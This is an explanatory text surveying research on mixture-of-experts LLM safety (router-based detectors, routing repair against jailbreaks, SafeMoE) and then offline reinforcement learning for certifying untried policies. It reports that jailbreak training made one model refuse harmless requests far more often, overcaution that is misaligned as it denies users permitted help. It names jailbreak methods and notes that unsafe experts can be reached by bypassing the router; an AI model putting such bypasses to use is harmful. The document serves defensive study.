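Router scores can contain information about danger that the router doesn't use. In *Reading, Not Manipulating*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both images and text. They trained a simple classifier on the router scores for the last token of each request, and the system sent a fixed refusal whenever the classifier labelled a request unsafe. On requests that paired an image with a question, this cut the error rate from 33.6% to 4.4% for one model and from 67.8% to 5.4% for another. It also raised false refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 5.5% for the first model and 12% for the second. When the team instead steered the first model's router towards experts associated with refusal, the error rate fell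 only to 32.1%.

The signal was spread across many experts. A classifier that read 64 randomly chosen experts per layer, out of 128, did almost as well as one that read them all. With only eight, it wrongly refused about twice as many harmless requests. A classifier that read the model's other internal activations also did about as well, so the information isn't unique to routing.

This detector worked on two unfamiliar benchmarks without retraining, but it needed training examples of some kinds of danger. One category paired a dangerous image with a harmless question. The share of these requests that got past the safeguards was 14.5% when the training data included examples of the category and 83.4% when it didn't, which is nearly the same as the 84.5% with no detector. The information in the router scores may therefore be of little use for a requirement that has no labelled examples.

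### Rerouting or repair

Developers can also retrain the router. This can be useful even when nobody intends to change the router's behaviour, because fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task can alter how it routes harmful requests. Kim, Song and colleagues measured this effect in several models in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025). When they fine-tuned OLMoE, a small open model, on conversation summaries mixed with some harmful examples, the share of unsafe replies in their test rose from 0 to 62%. Adding a penalty for routing harmful requests differently from the original model reduced that share to 5%. The penalty preserves a behaviour that the model already had, so it wouldn't help with a requirement that the original model never met.

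Safety training might give a model new behaviour, or it might only steer requests away from the experts that contribute to harmful replies. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which happens in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They fine-tuned all of OLMoE's parameters to resist *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They then forced the retrained model to route each prompt as the original model had. The table shows the share of replies that an automated judge rated harmless for three jailbreak methods. RASA is their own training method.

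| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning, old routes | RASA, old routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

Restoring the old routes removed between about half and three-quarters of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. Much of the apparent repair therefore came from selecting experts better, and a new kind of prompt could still reach the experts involved in the unsafe replies.

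RASA compares each successful jailbreak with a plain version of the same request that the model refuses, and finds the experts that run more often for the jailbreak. It trains only those experts to refuse, with the router held fixed. Then it holds the experts fixed and trains the router to route the jailbreak like the plain request. It alternates between these two steps.

The table makes RASA look slightly better than it should, because RASA's training keeps the routing close to the original, so restoring the old routes disturbs its model less. But Liang and colleagues also have more direct evidence from swapping experts between models. When they put the original versions of the repaired experts back into the RASA model, the harmless share fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Doing the same with an equal number of randomly chosen experts reduced it only to 0.92. Moving just the repaired experts into the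 original model raised its harmless share from 0.10 to 0.74.

The repair made the models somewhat more cautious. After training against all three jailbreaks, a larger model, Qwen3-30B, refused 24% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, up from 5%. Attacks that adapted over several turns still succeeded about half the time, even against a version of RASA built for multi-turn conversations.

Meng and colleagues avoid relying on the router by using *shared experts*, which run on every token regardless of the router's choice. Many recent models include them. The team trained only small add-ons to these experts, equal to at most 0.25% of the model's parameters. This reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 60%, and average performance on five general benchmarks fell by no more than 1.4%. The router can't exclude a shared expert, but the shared expert's output is only added to that of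 the other experts, so it can't override them.

### Can unsafe experts produce safe replies?

SafeMoE, the system that Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) built in *Dialectics of Alignment*, seems to get a missing behaviour from routing alone. Kim and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated method. The system is meant to give replies that are both safe and informative. For example, a user who asks how to dump factory wastewater in a river unnoticed should learn about the legal risks and cheaper ways to treat it, instead of getting a bare refusal.

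The team started with Mistral-7B, a model with few safeguards, and trained a separate expert on *unsafe* replies in each of up to 18 categories of harm. Each expert is a *low-rank adapter*, a pair of small matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$ whose product adjusts the base model's weights $W$. The team then froze the base model and the experts, and trained only the routers, on 800 safe and informative replies written by GPT-4. These covered just four of the categories. The output of a layer is

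$$h = Wx + \sum_{i\in T} w_i\,B_iA_i\,x$$

where $T$ again contains the two experts with the highest scores.

An automated judge rated 90.8% of replies from SafeMoE with 18 experts as safe, compared with 17.4% for the base model. Informativeness, which the judge scored from 1 to 10 for safe replies only, rose from 5.6 to 8.1. Three of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with about 98% of the judge's "safe" labels. Without the router, individual experts gave safe replies only 2.8% of the time on average.

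No selector of finished replies could have done this. Even a perfect selector that read one reply from each of the 18 experts would find a safe reply for at most 18 × 2.8%, or about 50%, of requests, and only if no two experts succeeded on the same request.

Safety depended on how the router used the experts. In one test, the router picked a single expert for each token and used it in every layer, which is close to switching between whole unsafe models at each token. With this method, 84% of the replies were safe. When the router picked one expert at the start and kept it for the whole reply, the replies became unsafe. The same experts had behavioural coverage when the router could switch at every token, but apparently not when it had to use one expert throughout.

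This doesn't mean that a router can supply any behaviour its experts lack, because the base model runs on every token and contributes its own language ability, and the 800 examples showed the router what the new requirement called for. Hashemzadeh and colleagues tried to separate these contributions by changing the experts and training the router on the same 800 examples each time. The figures below are averages for the four categories those examples covered.

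| System | Safe replies | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 16.1% | 5.4 |
| Router with four random, untrained experts | 80.5% | 1.1 |
| Router with four experts trained only to refuse | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| Router with experts trained on medicine, finance and similar subjects | 15.7% | 2.0 |
| Router with four unsafe experts | 83.5% | 7.5 |
| Router with four experts trained on 8,000 safe replies | 88.2% | 8.2 |

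Hashemzadeh and colleagues conclude that the experts supply knowledge and the router supplies safety. They argue that the router cannot store facts about chemistry or fraud because it outputs only mixing weights. The informativeness scores support this, since they vary with the choice of experts.

With random experts, the router reached almost the same safety score as with unsafe ones, but an informativeness score of 1.1 means that the replies were irrelevant, and an irrelevant reply can easily be harmless. With the subject experts, the same router training left the system about as unsafe as the base model. So the router needed experts whose adjustments it could combine into a safe reply, and nobody could have told from the experts' own behaviour which ones would work. The team acknowledges that the subject experts didn't closely match the four categories, so the comparison doesn't show that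 harmful training data is necessary.

Training directly on the required behaviour still gave the best combination of safety and informativeness, but it took ten times as many safe examples. When the experts and the router both learned from only the 800 safe replies, 73.1% of the model's replies were safe, ten points below the version with unsafe experts. When the whole base model was fine-tuned on those 800 replies, only 16% of its replies were safe. Its informativeness also fell to 1.7, well below the untouched model's, so the poor result may be partly due to how the team ran that training.

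SafeMoE therefore fills a coverage gap by training the selector on the new requirement. With only 20 examples per category, or 80 in all, the four-expert version already gave safe replies 81.6% of the time across all the categories tested. A router trained only for an older objective would have had no such examples.

The unsafe experts also remain inside the system. The team warns that "safety is one routing choice away from collapse" and that anyone with access to the weights could bypass the router and recover the harmful knowledge. It therefore restricts who can obtain the model.

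## Can existing data show whether an untried behaviour is safe?

Hashemzadeh and colleagues ran a combination of unsafe experts, checked its replies, and found that it could give safe ones. A hospital can't always test a robot or a treatment that way, because the test might hurt someone. Offline reinforcement learning relies on records of past decisions instead. One of its basic tasks is *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data from one policy to estimate how well another would do. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems as examples of where this matters, because patients, students and users are part of the environment and are hard to simulate.

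An operator choosing among existing policies may therefore have an adequate one without being able to show it. In that case, the set has behavioural coverage, but the records contain too little of the adequate policy's behaviour to distinguish it from one that fails. More testing can solve this problem, whereas a coverage gap requires a new policy.

### Three options and a 1% limit

Suppose a requirement allows violations in at most 1% of trials, and the operator has three options with these invented records:

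| Option | Trials | Violations | Average | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 5.2% |
| B | 500 | 10 | 2% | 3.4% |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0% | 45% |

The upper bound is the true violation rate at which a record this good would turn up only 5% of the time. For an option with no violations in $n$ trials, it is the value of $u$ that solves

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05$$

With $n = 5$, this gives about 45%. An option that fails in 13% of trials would still get through five trials without a failure about half the time, so C's perfect record is weak evidence of safety.

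An operator who picks the lowest average chooses C, while one who picks the lowest upper bound chooses B. B exceeds the 1% limit, since its average is 2% and even the matching 95% lower bound on its true rate is about 1.1%. Neither operator can certify any of the three, because none has an upper bound of 1% or less. C may still be adequate. If its true rate is 0.2%, it is the only option that meets the requirement, but the operator who goes by upper bounds rejects it, and the one who goes by averages chooses it from only five trials.

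To certify the limit with a clean record, an option needs enough trials that a violation rate of 1% would probably have shown itself:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge 299$$

One violation raises the required number of trials to 473, and two raise it to 628. Even an option with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 trials without a violation only 22% of the time.

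Testing more options requires more trials of each. If 20 options all had a true rate just above 1%, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 64%. Keeping that chance below 5% takes about 600 clean trials per option. The trials also have to resemble future use, since 300 deliveries on dry mornings are no evidence about wet ones.

### Learning from another policy's records

C has only five trials, but A and B have 1,500 between them, and in some of those they may have acted as C would have. *Importance sampling* makes use of this by giving more weight to the runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If $\pi_D$ is the policy that produced the data and $\pi$ is the new one, a run of $H$ steps gets the weight

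$$\frac{\pi(a_1\mid s_1)}{\pi_D(a_1\mid s_1)}\times\cdots\times\frac{\pi(a_H\mid s_H)}{\pi_D(a_H\mid s_H)}$$

Each fraction compares how likely the two policies are to take the recorded action in that state.

The weighted average of the recorded costs is then correct on average, if the old policy sometimes takes each action the new one would take. But the ratios multiply at every step. Suppose the old policy chose left or right at random and the new one always goes left. Over 20 steps, only about one recorded run in a million went left every time, and the estimate depends entirely on those runs. Jiang and Xie call this the "curse of horizon".

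Other methods compare individual situations instead of whole runs, which helps in the example of the delivery robot's two corridors. Policy A kept left in both, policy B kept right in both, and the only dry route was right in the first corridor and left in the second. No logged trip followed that route, so importance sampling cannot evaluate it. However, B's trips show what happens on the right of the first corridor, and A's show what happens on the left of the second. If the robot passes through the same doorway between the corridors whichever side it keeps to, these trips together are enough to evaluate the route.

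The *concentrability coefficient* measures how well data cover a policy in this piecewise sense. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data do:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure over state-action pairs, and $d^D$ is each pair's share of the records. (The coverage coefficient for best-of-N sampling averages similar ratios over replies.) If A and B logged the same number of trips, each of the four corridor choices makes up a quarter of the data. The dry route splits its time equally between two of them, so its coefficient is 2. A route over the side ramp has an infinite coefficient because no policy ever took the ramp.

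For one standard method, Jiang and Xie show that the error in a policy's estimated total is at most, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total, $n$ is the number of recorded steps, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. $\mathcal F$ is the collection of *value functions* the method considers, each of which predicts the future total from any state and action. The amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C_\pi$.

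This guarantee is far too loose to certify a 1% limit. Suppose a run's total cost is at most 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Even ignoring the constant and the logarithm, keeping the error to 1 percentage point would take 100 million times $C_\pi$ recorded steps. A direct test could certify the policy with 299 runs without a violation. The formula describes a worst case, and real problems usually need much less data. Still, an operator who can safely run a direct test should do so.

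Some researchers use the average ratio instead of the largest. *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with two actions in which the largest ratio can be enormous while the average stays below 1.5. Suppose the data contain the second action once in 10,000 records and the new policy takes it once in 100. The largest ratio is 100, but it hardly affects the average because the action is rare. Using the average is reasonable for estimating reward but can be misleading for a strict safety limit. If the rare action always causes a violation, it uses up the 1% allowance by itself, and 10,000 records contain only about one example of it.

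Checking an estimate is also harder than in ordinary machine learning, where a developer can compare two models on data that neither has seen. Jiang and Xie point out that the usual offline methods can't choose between two value functions, even if one is exactly right, because the data record only one step at a time and each function fills in the rest with its own predictions. One method avoids this problem by grouping the situations to which each function gives nearly the same value, but it requires the data to cover the policy in every simplified model the grouping creates. Two teams could therefore produce conflicting estimates of a robot's violation rate from the same log and have no straightforward way to tell which is more accurate.

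### Covering every policy or only one

How much data a selector needs depends on how it chooses. If it takes the policy with the best estimate, it can choose one that the data covers poorly and that looks good only by chance, as happened with C. The usual guarantee for this rule therefore requires *all-policy coverage*, meaning that $C_\pi$ is reasonably small for every candidate.

All-policy coverage is impossible in some problems. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of choices leads somewhere different. Twenty choices between two actions produce about a million routes, so at least one route has a coefficient of about a million or more, however an operator collects the data. All-policy coverage is more realistic when many routes lead back to the same few situations.

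*Single-policy coverage* requires only that the data cover one good policy. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the example of autonomous driving, where the data usually come from human drivers and cover little beyond what those drivers do. A selector can use such data if it discounts estimates based on few records.

### What pessimism promises

Choosing by a cautious bound instead of an average is called *pessimism*. The selector takes the policy with the highest lower bound on reward or, if it is minimising cost, the one with the lowest upper bound, as the cautious operator did in choosing B.

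The guarantee follows in one line. Let $c_i$ be the true cost of option $i$ and $U_i$ its upper bound, and suppose that all the bounds hold. If the selector picks option $k$ because $U_k$ is the lowest, then for any other option $j$,

$$c_k \le U_k \le U_j = c_j + (U_j - c_j)$$

So the chosen option's violation rate is at most option $j$'s rate plus the slack in $j$'s bound. If the data cover $j$ well, the slack is small and the choice is nearly as good as $j$ or better. For the operator who chose B, comparison with A guarantees a violation rate no higher than 5.2%. Comparison with C guarantees only a rate no higher than 45%, which is useless and would remain so even if C never failed.

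Jiang and Xie prove a version for problems with many steps. With high probability, the policy $\hat\pi$ that a pessimistic selector returns satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi) - E_\pi$$

for any policy $\pi$ in the candidate set $\Pi$ that one cares to compare it with. $J$ is the expected total reward. The allowance $E_\pi$ is, up to a constant factor, the earlier bound on the error in estimating $\pi$, with $|\mathcal F|$ multiplied by the number of candidates. That number matters because testing more options gives more of them a chance to look good by luck. The only coefficient in $E_\pi$ is that of the comparison policy, so the rest of the set can be badly recorded without doing any harm. If the data never visit something that $\pi$ does, $C_\pi$ is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing relative to $\pi$.

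The formula doesn't include a safety limit. If every well-recorded policy violates the requirement in 2% of trials, a pessimistic selector will choose a policy with a violation rate near 2%. The same holds for a variant that seeks the largest guaranteed improvement over a reference policy. When the reference is the policy that produced the data, its coefficient is 1, and the new policy is never worse than the reference as long as the true environment is among the models the method considers. Jiang and Xie note that this guarantee can be attractive in industry. But if the old policy breaks the safety limit, the new one may too.

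The data can sometimes support a conclusion about a situation they don't contain. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) divides the possible loss into a part from situations the data cover and a part from situations they don't. The second part is small if all the value functions that fit the data give nearly the same predictions in those uncovered situations.

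Suppose an engineer assumes that slopes and high speed each add a fixed amount to a robot's risk of skidding. The logs cover slow trips on level floors, slow trips on slopes and fast trips on level floors. From these, the engineer estimates a 0.1% baseline risk, plus 0.2 percentage points on a slope and 0.3 at high speed. The model then predicts a 0.6% risk for a fast trip on a slope, which nobody has ever tried. This prediction depends on the assumption that the two effects add, and the logs can't test that assumption because they contain no fast trips on slopes. If speed and slope together are much more dangerous than the sum of their separate effects, the true risk will be well above 0.6%.

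Deep learning weakens the guarantee further. According to Jiang and Xie, the methods in the proofs require either solving a difficult optimisation problem or having a trustworthy margin of error for every situation and action. Practical systems that use neural networks approximate these requirements in ways that mean the proofs no longer hold. Many systems penalise a policy for taking actions that were rare in the data, but the usual penalty is logarithmic, so a policy can still become far more likely to take some of those actions.

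### What no method can do

If the old policy never took an action a good policy needs, more data of the same kind can't help. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, give the example of a clumsy doctor who always uses the same treatment. Records from a million more patients would provide no evidence about the alternatives. Their guarantee for arbitrary data includes a constant that doesn't shrink as the data grow. For each step, they take the probability that the best policy has left the recorded situations by that step, and the constant is the sum of these probabilities. If each of 10 steps can earn one point and the best policy takes an unrecorded action at step 4, the constant is 7 of the 10 possible points.

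Theorists have found that several plausible assumptions linking what the data contain to what they lack are not enough to predict how an untried policy will do. Che describes a result by Wang and colleagues for problems in which $d$ features describe every situation and action, each policy's value is an exact weighted sum of those features, and the data cover every feature. Those conditions would be sufficient in ordinary prediction problems, but here the amount of data needed can still grow as $(d/2)^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 10 features and 10 steps, that is nearly 10 million. Small errors multiply because the method must base each step's prediction on its prediction for the next step. Che also points out that under such assumptions, knowing how well policy A does gives no information about policy B.

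Covering every policy doesn't always help either. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that even with good concentrability and a value function that the model can represent exactly, the data needed can grow with the number of states. One difficulty is that the data can include situations no policy would ever reach, such as Che's example of a cleaning robot that somebody once placed on a shelf. The learner has no way to identify these records as irrelevant, so they distort its estimates. Logs of complete runs avoid this problem. If they cover every policy, and every policy's value is a weighted sum of known features, a manageable amount of data is enough.

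A newer result concerns data that cover only the best policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, construct a problem in which the learner knows that one of just four value functions is correct, and the data cover the best policy with a coefficient of at most 2. The first move leads to one of two large groups of intermediate states. In one group's destination the recorded action is the best available, and in the other's it isn't. To find out which first move leads to which group, the learner can look for the same intermediate state in two separate records, which rarely happens when there are many states. Otherwise it has to detect a small difference $\Delta$ in the immediate reward. Getting within $\epsilon$ of the best policy takes at least on the order of

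$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\min\Big\{\sqrt{|\mathcal S|},\ \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

records, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. With 100 million states and a difference of 0.01, the minimum is 10,000. Recording complete runs doesn't remove the problem if the runs are long. The result is compatible with the guarantee for pessimism, which assumes that $\mathcal F$ contains the correct value function of every candidate policy, while Liu and colleagues assume this only for the best one.

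A policy can even make the best possible choice in every recorded state and still earn nothing. Mao (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions*, gives a small example:

1. From the start, going right leads to a state that pays 1 at every step.
2. Going left leads to a junction. Going left again leads to a state that pays slightly more, which exactly makes up for the delay. Going right at the junction leads to no reward.
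3. The data cover the start and the state on the right, but not the junction.

Both first moves are equally good if the policy continues correctly, so a learner that has the true value of each move may choose left. It has no data at the junction, goes right, and earns zero. Going left was optimal only if the learner then acted correctly at the junction. The problem disappears if one action in each state is clearly the best, because the learner then follows the recorded route.

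These results describe worst cases. They show that no method can work on every problem that satisfies the stated assumptions with only a modest amount of data, but they don't show that a particular hospital's logs are useless. Yin and Wang note that offline methods often do far better in practice than such bounds suggest. An operator who relies on this needs some other reason to believe their problem is an easier one.

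### When the requirement is newer than the data

Data that was adequate for one objective can become inadequate when a new requirement is added. The logs may not include the quantity the requirement limits, because nobody thought to measure it. The relevant policies also change. An operator who has spent years recording fast routes will have plenty of data about the best policy under the old objective, but perhaps none about a policy that meets the new limit. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists limited coverage among the reasons it is hard to achieve both high reward and strict safety from a fixed dataset.

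Careful operation can make it harder to tell from existing data whether an untried behaviour is safe. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, consider robots whose operators stop them whenever they get too close to an obstacle, so the data contain few or no collisions. The last state before each stop counts as safe, even though the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle without the operator. The paper calls such states *safe-yet-infeasible* because they satisfy the constraint now, but no action can prevent a violation a few steps later.

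A method that learns from these records will find no safety violations. It may then give a perfect safety score to a policy that drives straight at walls, because the data don't record the operator's use of the switch. Pessimism about rarely recorded actions might not help, since the log may contain many examples of driving towards a wall but none of what would have happened if the operator hadn't intervened.

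Xue and colleagues try to fill this gap with a language model that reads a plain-language description of the constraint and writes a program to label states as safe or unsafe. The program should be stricter than the real rule, so that it also flags states near a violation. The system then checks the program against up to 100 recorded violations, if there are any, and requires it to flag all of them. It also checks that the program flags a reasonable share of the states previously recorded as safe. If either check fails, the language model tries again.

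The system uses the program to relabel the old data and learns a model of how the robot moves. It simulates what would have happened after the recorded states, keeps the simulated runs that end in a violation, and uses them to learn which states lead unavoidably to danger. The strict labels help because the simulations need fewer steps, and errors in the movement model accumulate with every step.

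On simulated tasks with no violations in the training data, this improved safety performance by more than 400% over the original methods, but that doesn't establish that the policies would meet any particular limit. The paper's strongest theorem assumes that the robot's true movement always lies within the range predicted by several learned models, even where there is no data. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice, and a second theorem allows for some error. Momentum near a wall is a favourable case because a robot moves in much the same way a few centimetres further on. A model trained on dry floors has no comparable basis for predicting how the wheels will behave on wet ones.

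### When relabelling old data helps

Relabelling needs no simulation if the records already contain everything that determines the new cost. Suppose the hospital's logs give the robot's position at every moment, and the cleaners record which floors they mopped and when. An engineer can then work out when the robot crossed a wet floor, even though nobody tracked this during the deliveries, and can use each of ten thousand old deliveries as a trial of the new requirement.

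Relabelling works best for policies that the hospital has already used. Each policy's logs have a coefficient of 1 for that policy, so the operator can quickly identify those that break the new limit and perhaps certify one that doesn't. Relabelling can also support a new combination of old policies, as long as it stays within recorded situations. For example, once the engineer has added the wet-floor costs to the logs of A and B, they can use the data to show that switching between the two policies gives a dry route through the two corridors, avoiding both wet stretches, even though no robot has made that trip.

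If the cleaners kept no record, the engineer has to guess which floors were wet. A language model could write a plausible rule, such as treating every entrance as wet before nine in the morning, but data from more deliveries wouldn't correct a mistake in that rule. Concentrability wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because it measures how often a situation appears in the data, not whether the cost labels are correct.

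The logs contain no trips over the ramp, so even perfect labels can't show whether that route would meet a limit of 1 wet crossing per 100 deliveries, though they can show that all three existing driving styles break it. To find out about the ramp, the hospital needs new trips, perhaps about 300, with an attendant walking alongside. If the attendant stops the robot before it rolls onto a wet patch, the hospital should count the stop as a violation. Otherwise the new log will look safe for the same reason as the logs that Xue and colleagues describe.

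## Can a set of policies be prepared for requirements nobody has written yet?

The hospital may need new trips over the side ramp because none of its three driving styles ever goes there. A manufacturer can't foresee a ban on wet floors, but it could train a robot in enough different behaviours that one would suit whatever rule comes later. Researchers have proposed several ways to build such a set of behaviours, and for some of these methods they have proved which requirements the set would cover.

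### Training for variety

*Unsupervised skill discovery* trains a collection of policies, called skills, before anyone has defined a task. Its natural targets are the corners of the polytope of achievable occupancy measures, because every reward that depends only on the robot's state has a best policy at one of them. Each corner is also best for some reward. Eysenbach and colleagues define the *vertex discovery problem* as finding the smallest set of policies with at least one at every corner. A manufacturer that solved it would already have a best policy for any state-only reward a customer later specified.

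Many skill-discovery methods instead maximise *mutual information*, which here measures how much one glimpse of the robot reveals about which skill is running:

$$I(s;z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(s\mid z)\,\big\|\,\rho(s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is a skill, $\rho(s\mid z)$ is its occupancy measure, $\rho(s)$ is the average occupancy measure over all skills, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions differ. A skill adds more to the total when its occupancy measure is further from the average.

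Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the resulting skills lie at corners, but in general miss some corners, however many skills the developer asks for. At the optimum, every skill in use is equally far from the average, and any corner closer than that gets no skill. This limits the number of different skills. With $|\mathcal S|$ states, the position of the average has $|\mathcal S|-1$ unknowns, the shared distance is one more, and each different skill adds an equation. There can therefore be at most $|\mathcal S|$ different skills, with any further skills being duplicates, unless more corners than that happen to be equally far from the average. But the polytope can have up to $|\mathcal A|^{|\mathcal S|}$ corners, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. For 100 states and 4 actions, that is up to about $10^{60}$ corners and at most 100 different skills.

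Even in a very small problem, training can miss the policy the hospital needs. In the two corridors, if the robot runs A (always left) and B (always right) half the time each, one glimpse of it shows which policy it is running, which is worth 1 bit of information. Adding the two switching routes makes four equally likely skills. A glimpse of the robot on the left of corridor 1 then rules out two of the four, which is again worth 1 bit. No mixture of skills scores higher than 1 bit here, so training can stop at A and B, both of which cross a wet stretch. Training might also find the dry route, but including it would not raise the score.

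Eysenbach and colleagues show that two simple changes to the objective still leave some optimal policies missing: including actions in the mutual information, and training one policy for each state to spend as much time there as possible.

They also prove a positive result about further training. Suppose an adversary chooses the reward after the skills are finished, and the robot then adapts. Its loss is the reward it still misses, plus a penalty for how far its occupancy has moved from the starting point. The starting point with the smallest worst-case loss is the average occupancy of the skills. In the corridors, a fair coin flip between A and B produces this average. It is 1 bit away from all four corners, including the dry one. The coin flip itself still results in one wet stretch per trip.

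This result assumes an idealised form of learning that adjusts the occupancy measure directly and exactly, without exploring or collecting data. The result supports skill discovery as preparation for retraining, but it gives no such guarantee to an operator who wants to choose a finished policy.

### Sets that are complete for chosen features

A more modest goal is to cover every reward that is a weighted sum of chosen features, such as minutes used and wet floors crossed. A *convex coverage set* contains an optimal policy for every such weighting. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) build one with *optimistic linear support*, which chooses the weighting to train on next.

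Suppose the manufacturer had counted wet floors from the start. A policy's penalty is $(1-a)$ times its minutes plus $a$ times its wet crossings per 100 deliveries, and lower is better. Direct takes 6 minutes with 30 crossings, Cautious takes 9 with 12, and Quiet takes 11 with 2. Suppose also that a route over the ramp would take 14 minutes with no crossings. The method first trains at the two extreme weightings, $a=0$ and $a=1$, then repeatedly trains at weightings where the two best policies found so far tie.

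| Weight on crossings, $a$ | Best policy found by training | New ties to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Direct | |
| 1 | Ramp | 0.21 |
| 0.21 | Quiet | 0.15 and 0.60 |
| 0.15 | Cautious | 0.14 and 0.17 |
| 0.60, 0.14 and 0.17 | Nothing better | None |

Direct and Ramp tie at $a = 0.21$, each with a penalty of about 11.1. Training there finds Quiet, whose penalty is 9.1. Quiet ties with Direct at 0.15 and with Ramp at 0.60, so those are the next places to consider training. The method needs to check only the ties because the current set's largest shortfall always occurs at one of them (or at an extreme). If training at every tie finds nothing better, the set is complete. The method is "optimistic" because it calculates the most improvement each tie could offer, given the tasks already solved, and trains first where that number is highest.

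Alegre and colleagues prove that generalized policy improvement over a complete set of policies is optimal for every weighting, with no further training. In practice, a partial set may be enough. In a small game about collecting sunken treasure before time runs out, generalized policy improvement could reproduce the complete set after their method had trained only three policies. On a simulated robot arm with four features, their method solved the problem after five rounds of training, while competing methods had not matched it after fifteen.

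The guarantee concerns weighted sums, whereas a safety requirement is usually a limit. This difference matters little for limits on average totals of the features. The set includes a policy for the weighting that counts only wet crossings, and no policy has fewer crossings, so if any policy can meet a limit on crossings, some member of the set can too. With several limits at once, a random mixture of members may be necessary. With a limit of 1 crossing per 100 deliveries, for example, the hospital could use Quiet for half its deliveries and Ramp for the other half, averaging 12.5 minutes per delivery. No other way of driving would meet that limit faster on average.

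The guarantee may not cover other kinds of limit, even when the features are right. A rule that no single trip may cross more than one wet floor depends on how the crossings are spread over trips, which the averages don't show. Alegre and colleagues also consider only weights that are non-negative and add up to 1, so a developer has to define each feature such that a higher value is better, for example by counting minutes as a negative number.

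The problem is more basic if the list leaves out the feature that the new requirement is about. Suppose the manufacturer had chosen only minutes and close passes to people, and the ramp involves as many close passes as Quiet does. The ramp takes three minutes longer, so Quiet does at least as well under every weighting. Optimistic linear support would correctly leave the ramp out and stop with a set that is provably complete for minutes and close passes, but the hospital would still have no way to keep the robot dry.

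Using a separate feature for every state would avoid the need to choose a list of features. Alegre and colleagues point out that their method then solves the vertex discovery problem that Eysenbach and colleagues left open. This is true in principle, but each policy takes at least one training run, and 100 states can produce up to $10^{60}$ corners. The states must also distinguish wet floors from dry ones. If the robot's sensors record only its position, even a separate reward for each position can't express the ban.

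### Behavioral foundation models

*Behavioral foundation models* avoid training a separate policy for each weighting by training one network on a great many of them. The developer first learns a feature map $\varphi$, which turns each state into a list of numbers, from recorded experience without rewards. The network then learns a policy $\pi_z$ for each *task vector* $z$, which is a list of weights on those features. Given a new reward $r$, the system looks for the task vector that reproduces it most closely by *least squares*, which minimises the average squared error over recorded states:

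$$z_r = \arg\min_z\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\big(r(s)-\varphi(s)^\top z\big)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\varphi(s)\varphi(s)^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\varphi(s)\,r(s)\big]$$

The method returns $\pi_{z_r}$ immediately. This policy is optimal if some weighting of the features reproduces the reward exactly and training went perfectly. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni et al., 2025) describes the opposite extreme, where the reward is *orthogonal* to the features, meaning its average product with each of them is zero. The task vector is then also zero and contains no information about the task.

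The failure is harder to notice when the safety penalty is added to an existing reward, as it usually is. For example, a hospital robot might have a single feature, which is 1 in a crowded stretch of corridor and −1 in an empty one. Its ordinary reward is 1 for an empty stretch and −1 for a crowded one. The hospital then adds a penalty of 10 for wet floors. In the records, crowded and wet, crowded and dry, empty and wet, and empty and dry stretches are equally common.

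| Stretch | Feature | Old reward | New reward | Least-squares version of the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded, wet | 1 | −1 | −11 | −1 |
| Crowded, dry | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Empty, wet | −1 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Empty, dry | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average of the squared feature is 1, so the task vector is just the average product of feature and reward. For the old reward this is −1. For the new one it is

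$$z = \tfrac14\big[1(-11) + 1(-1) + (-1)(-9) + (-1)(1)\big] = -1$$

The penalties in the crowded and empty stretches cancel out, so the task vector and the policy are the same as before. Even a penalty of a million would change nothing. The calculation runs normally and returns a competent policy that drives straight through wet floors. The average squared error rises from 0 to 50, but the standard procedure doesn't check it.

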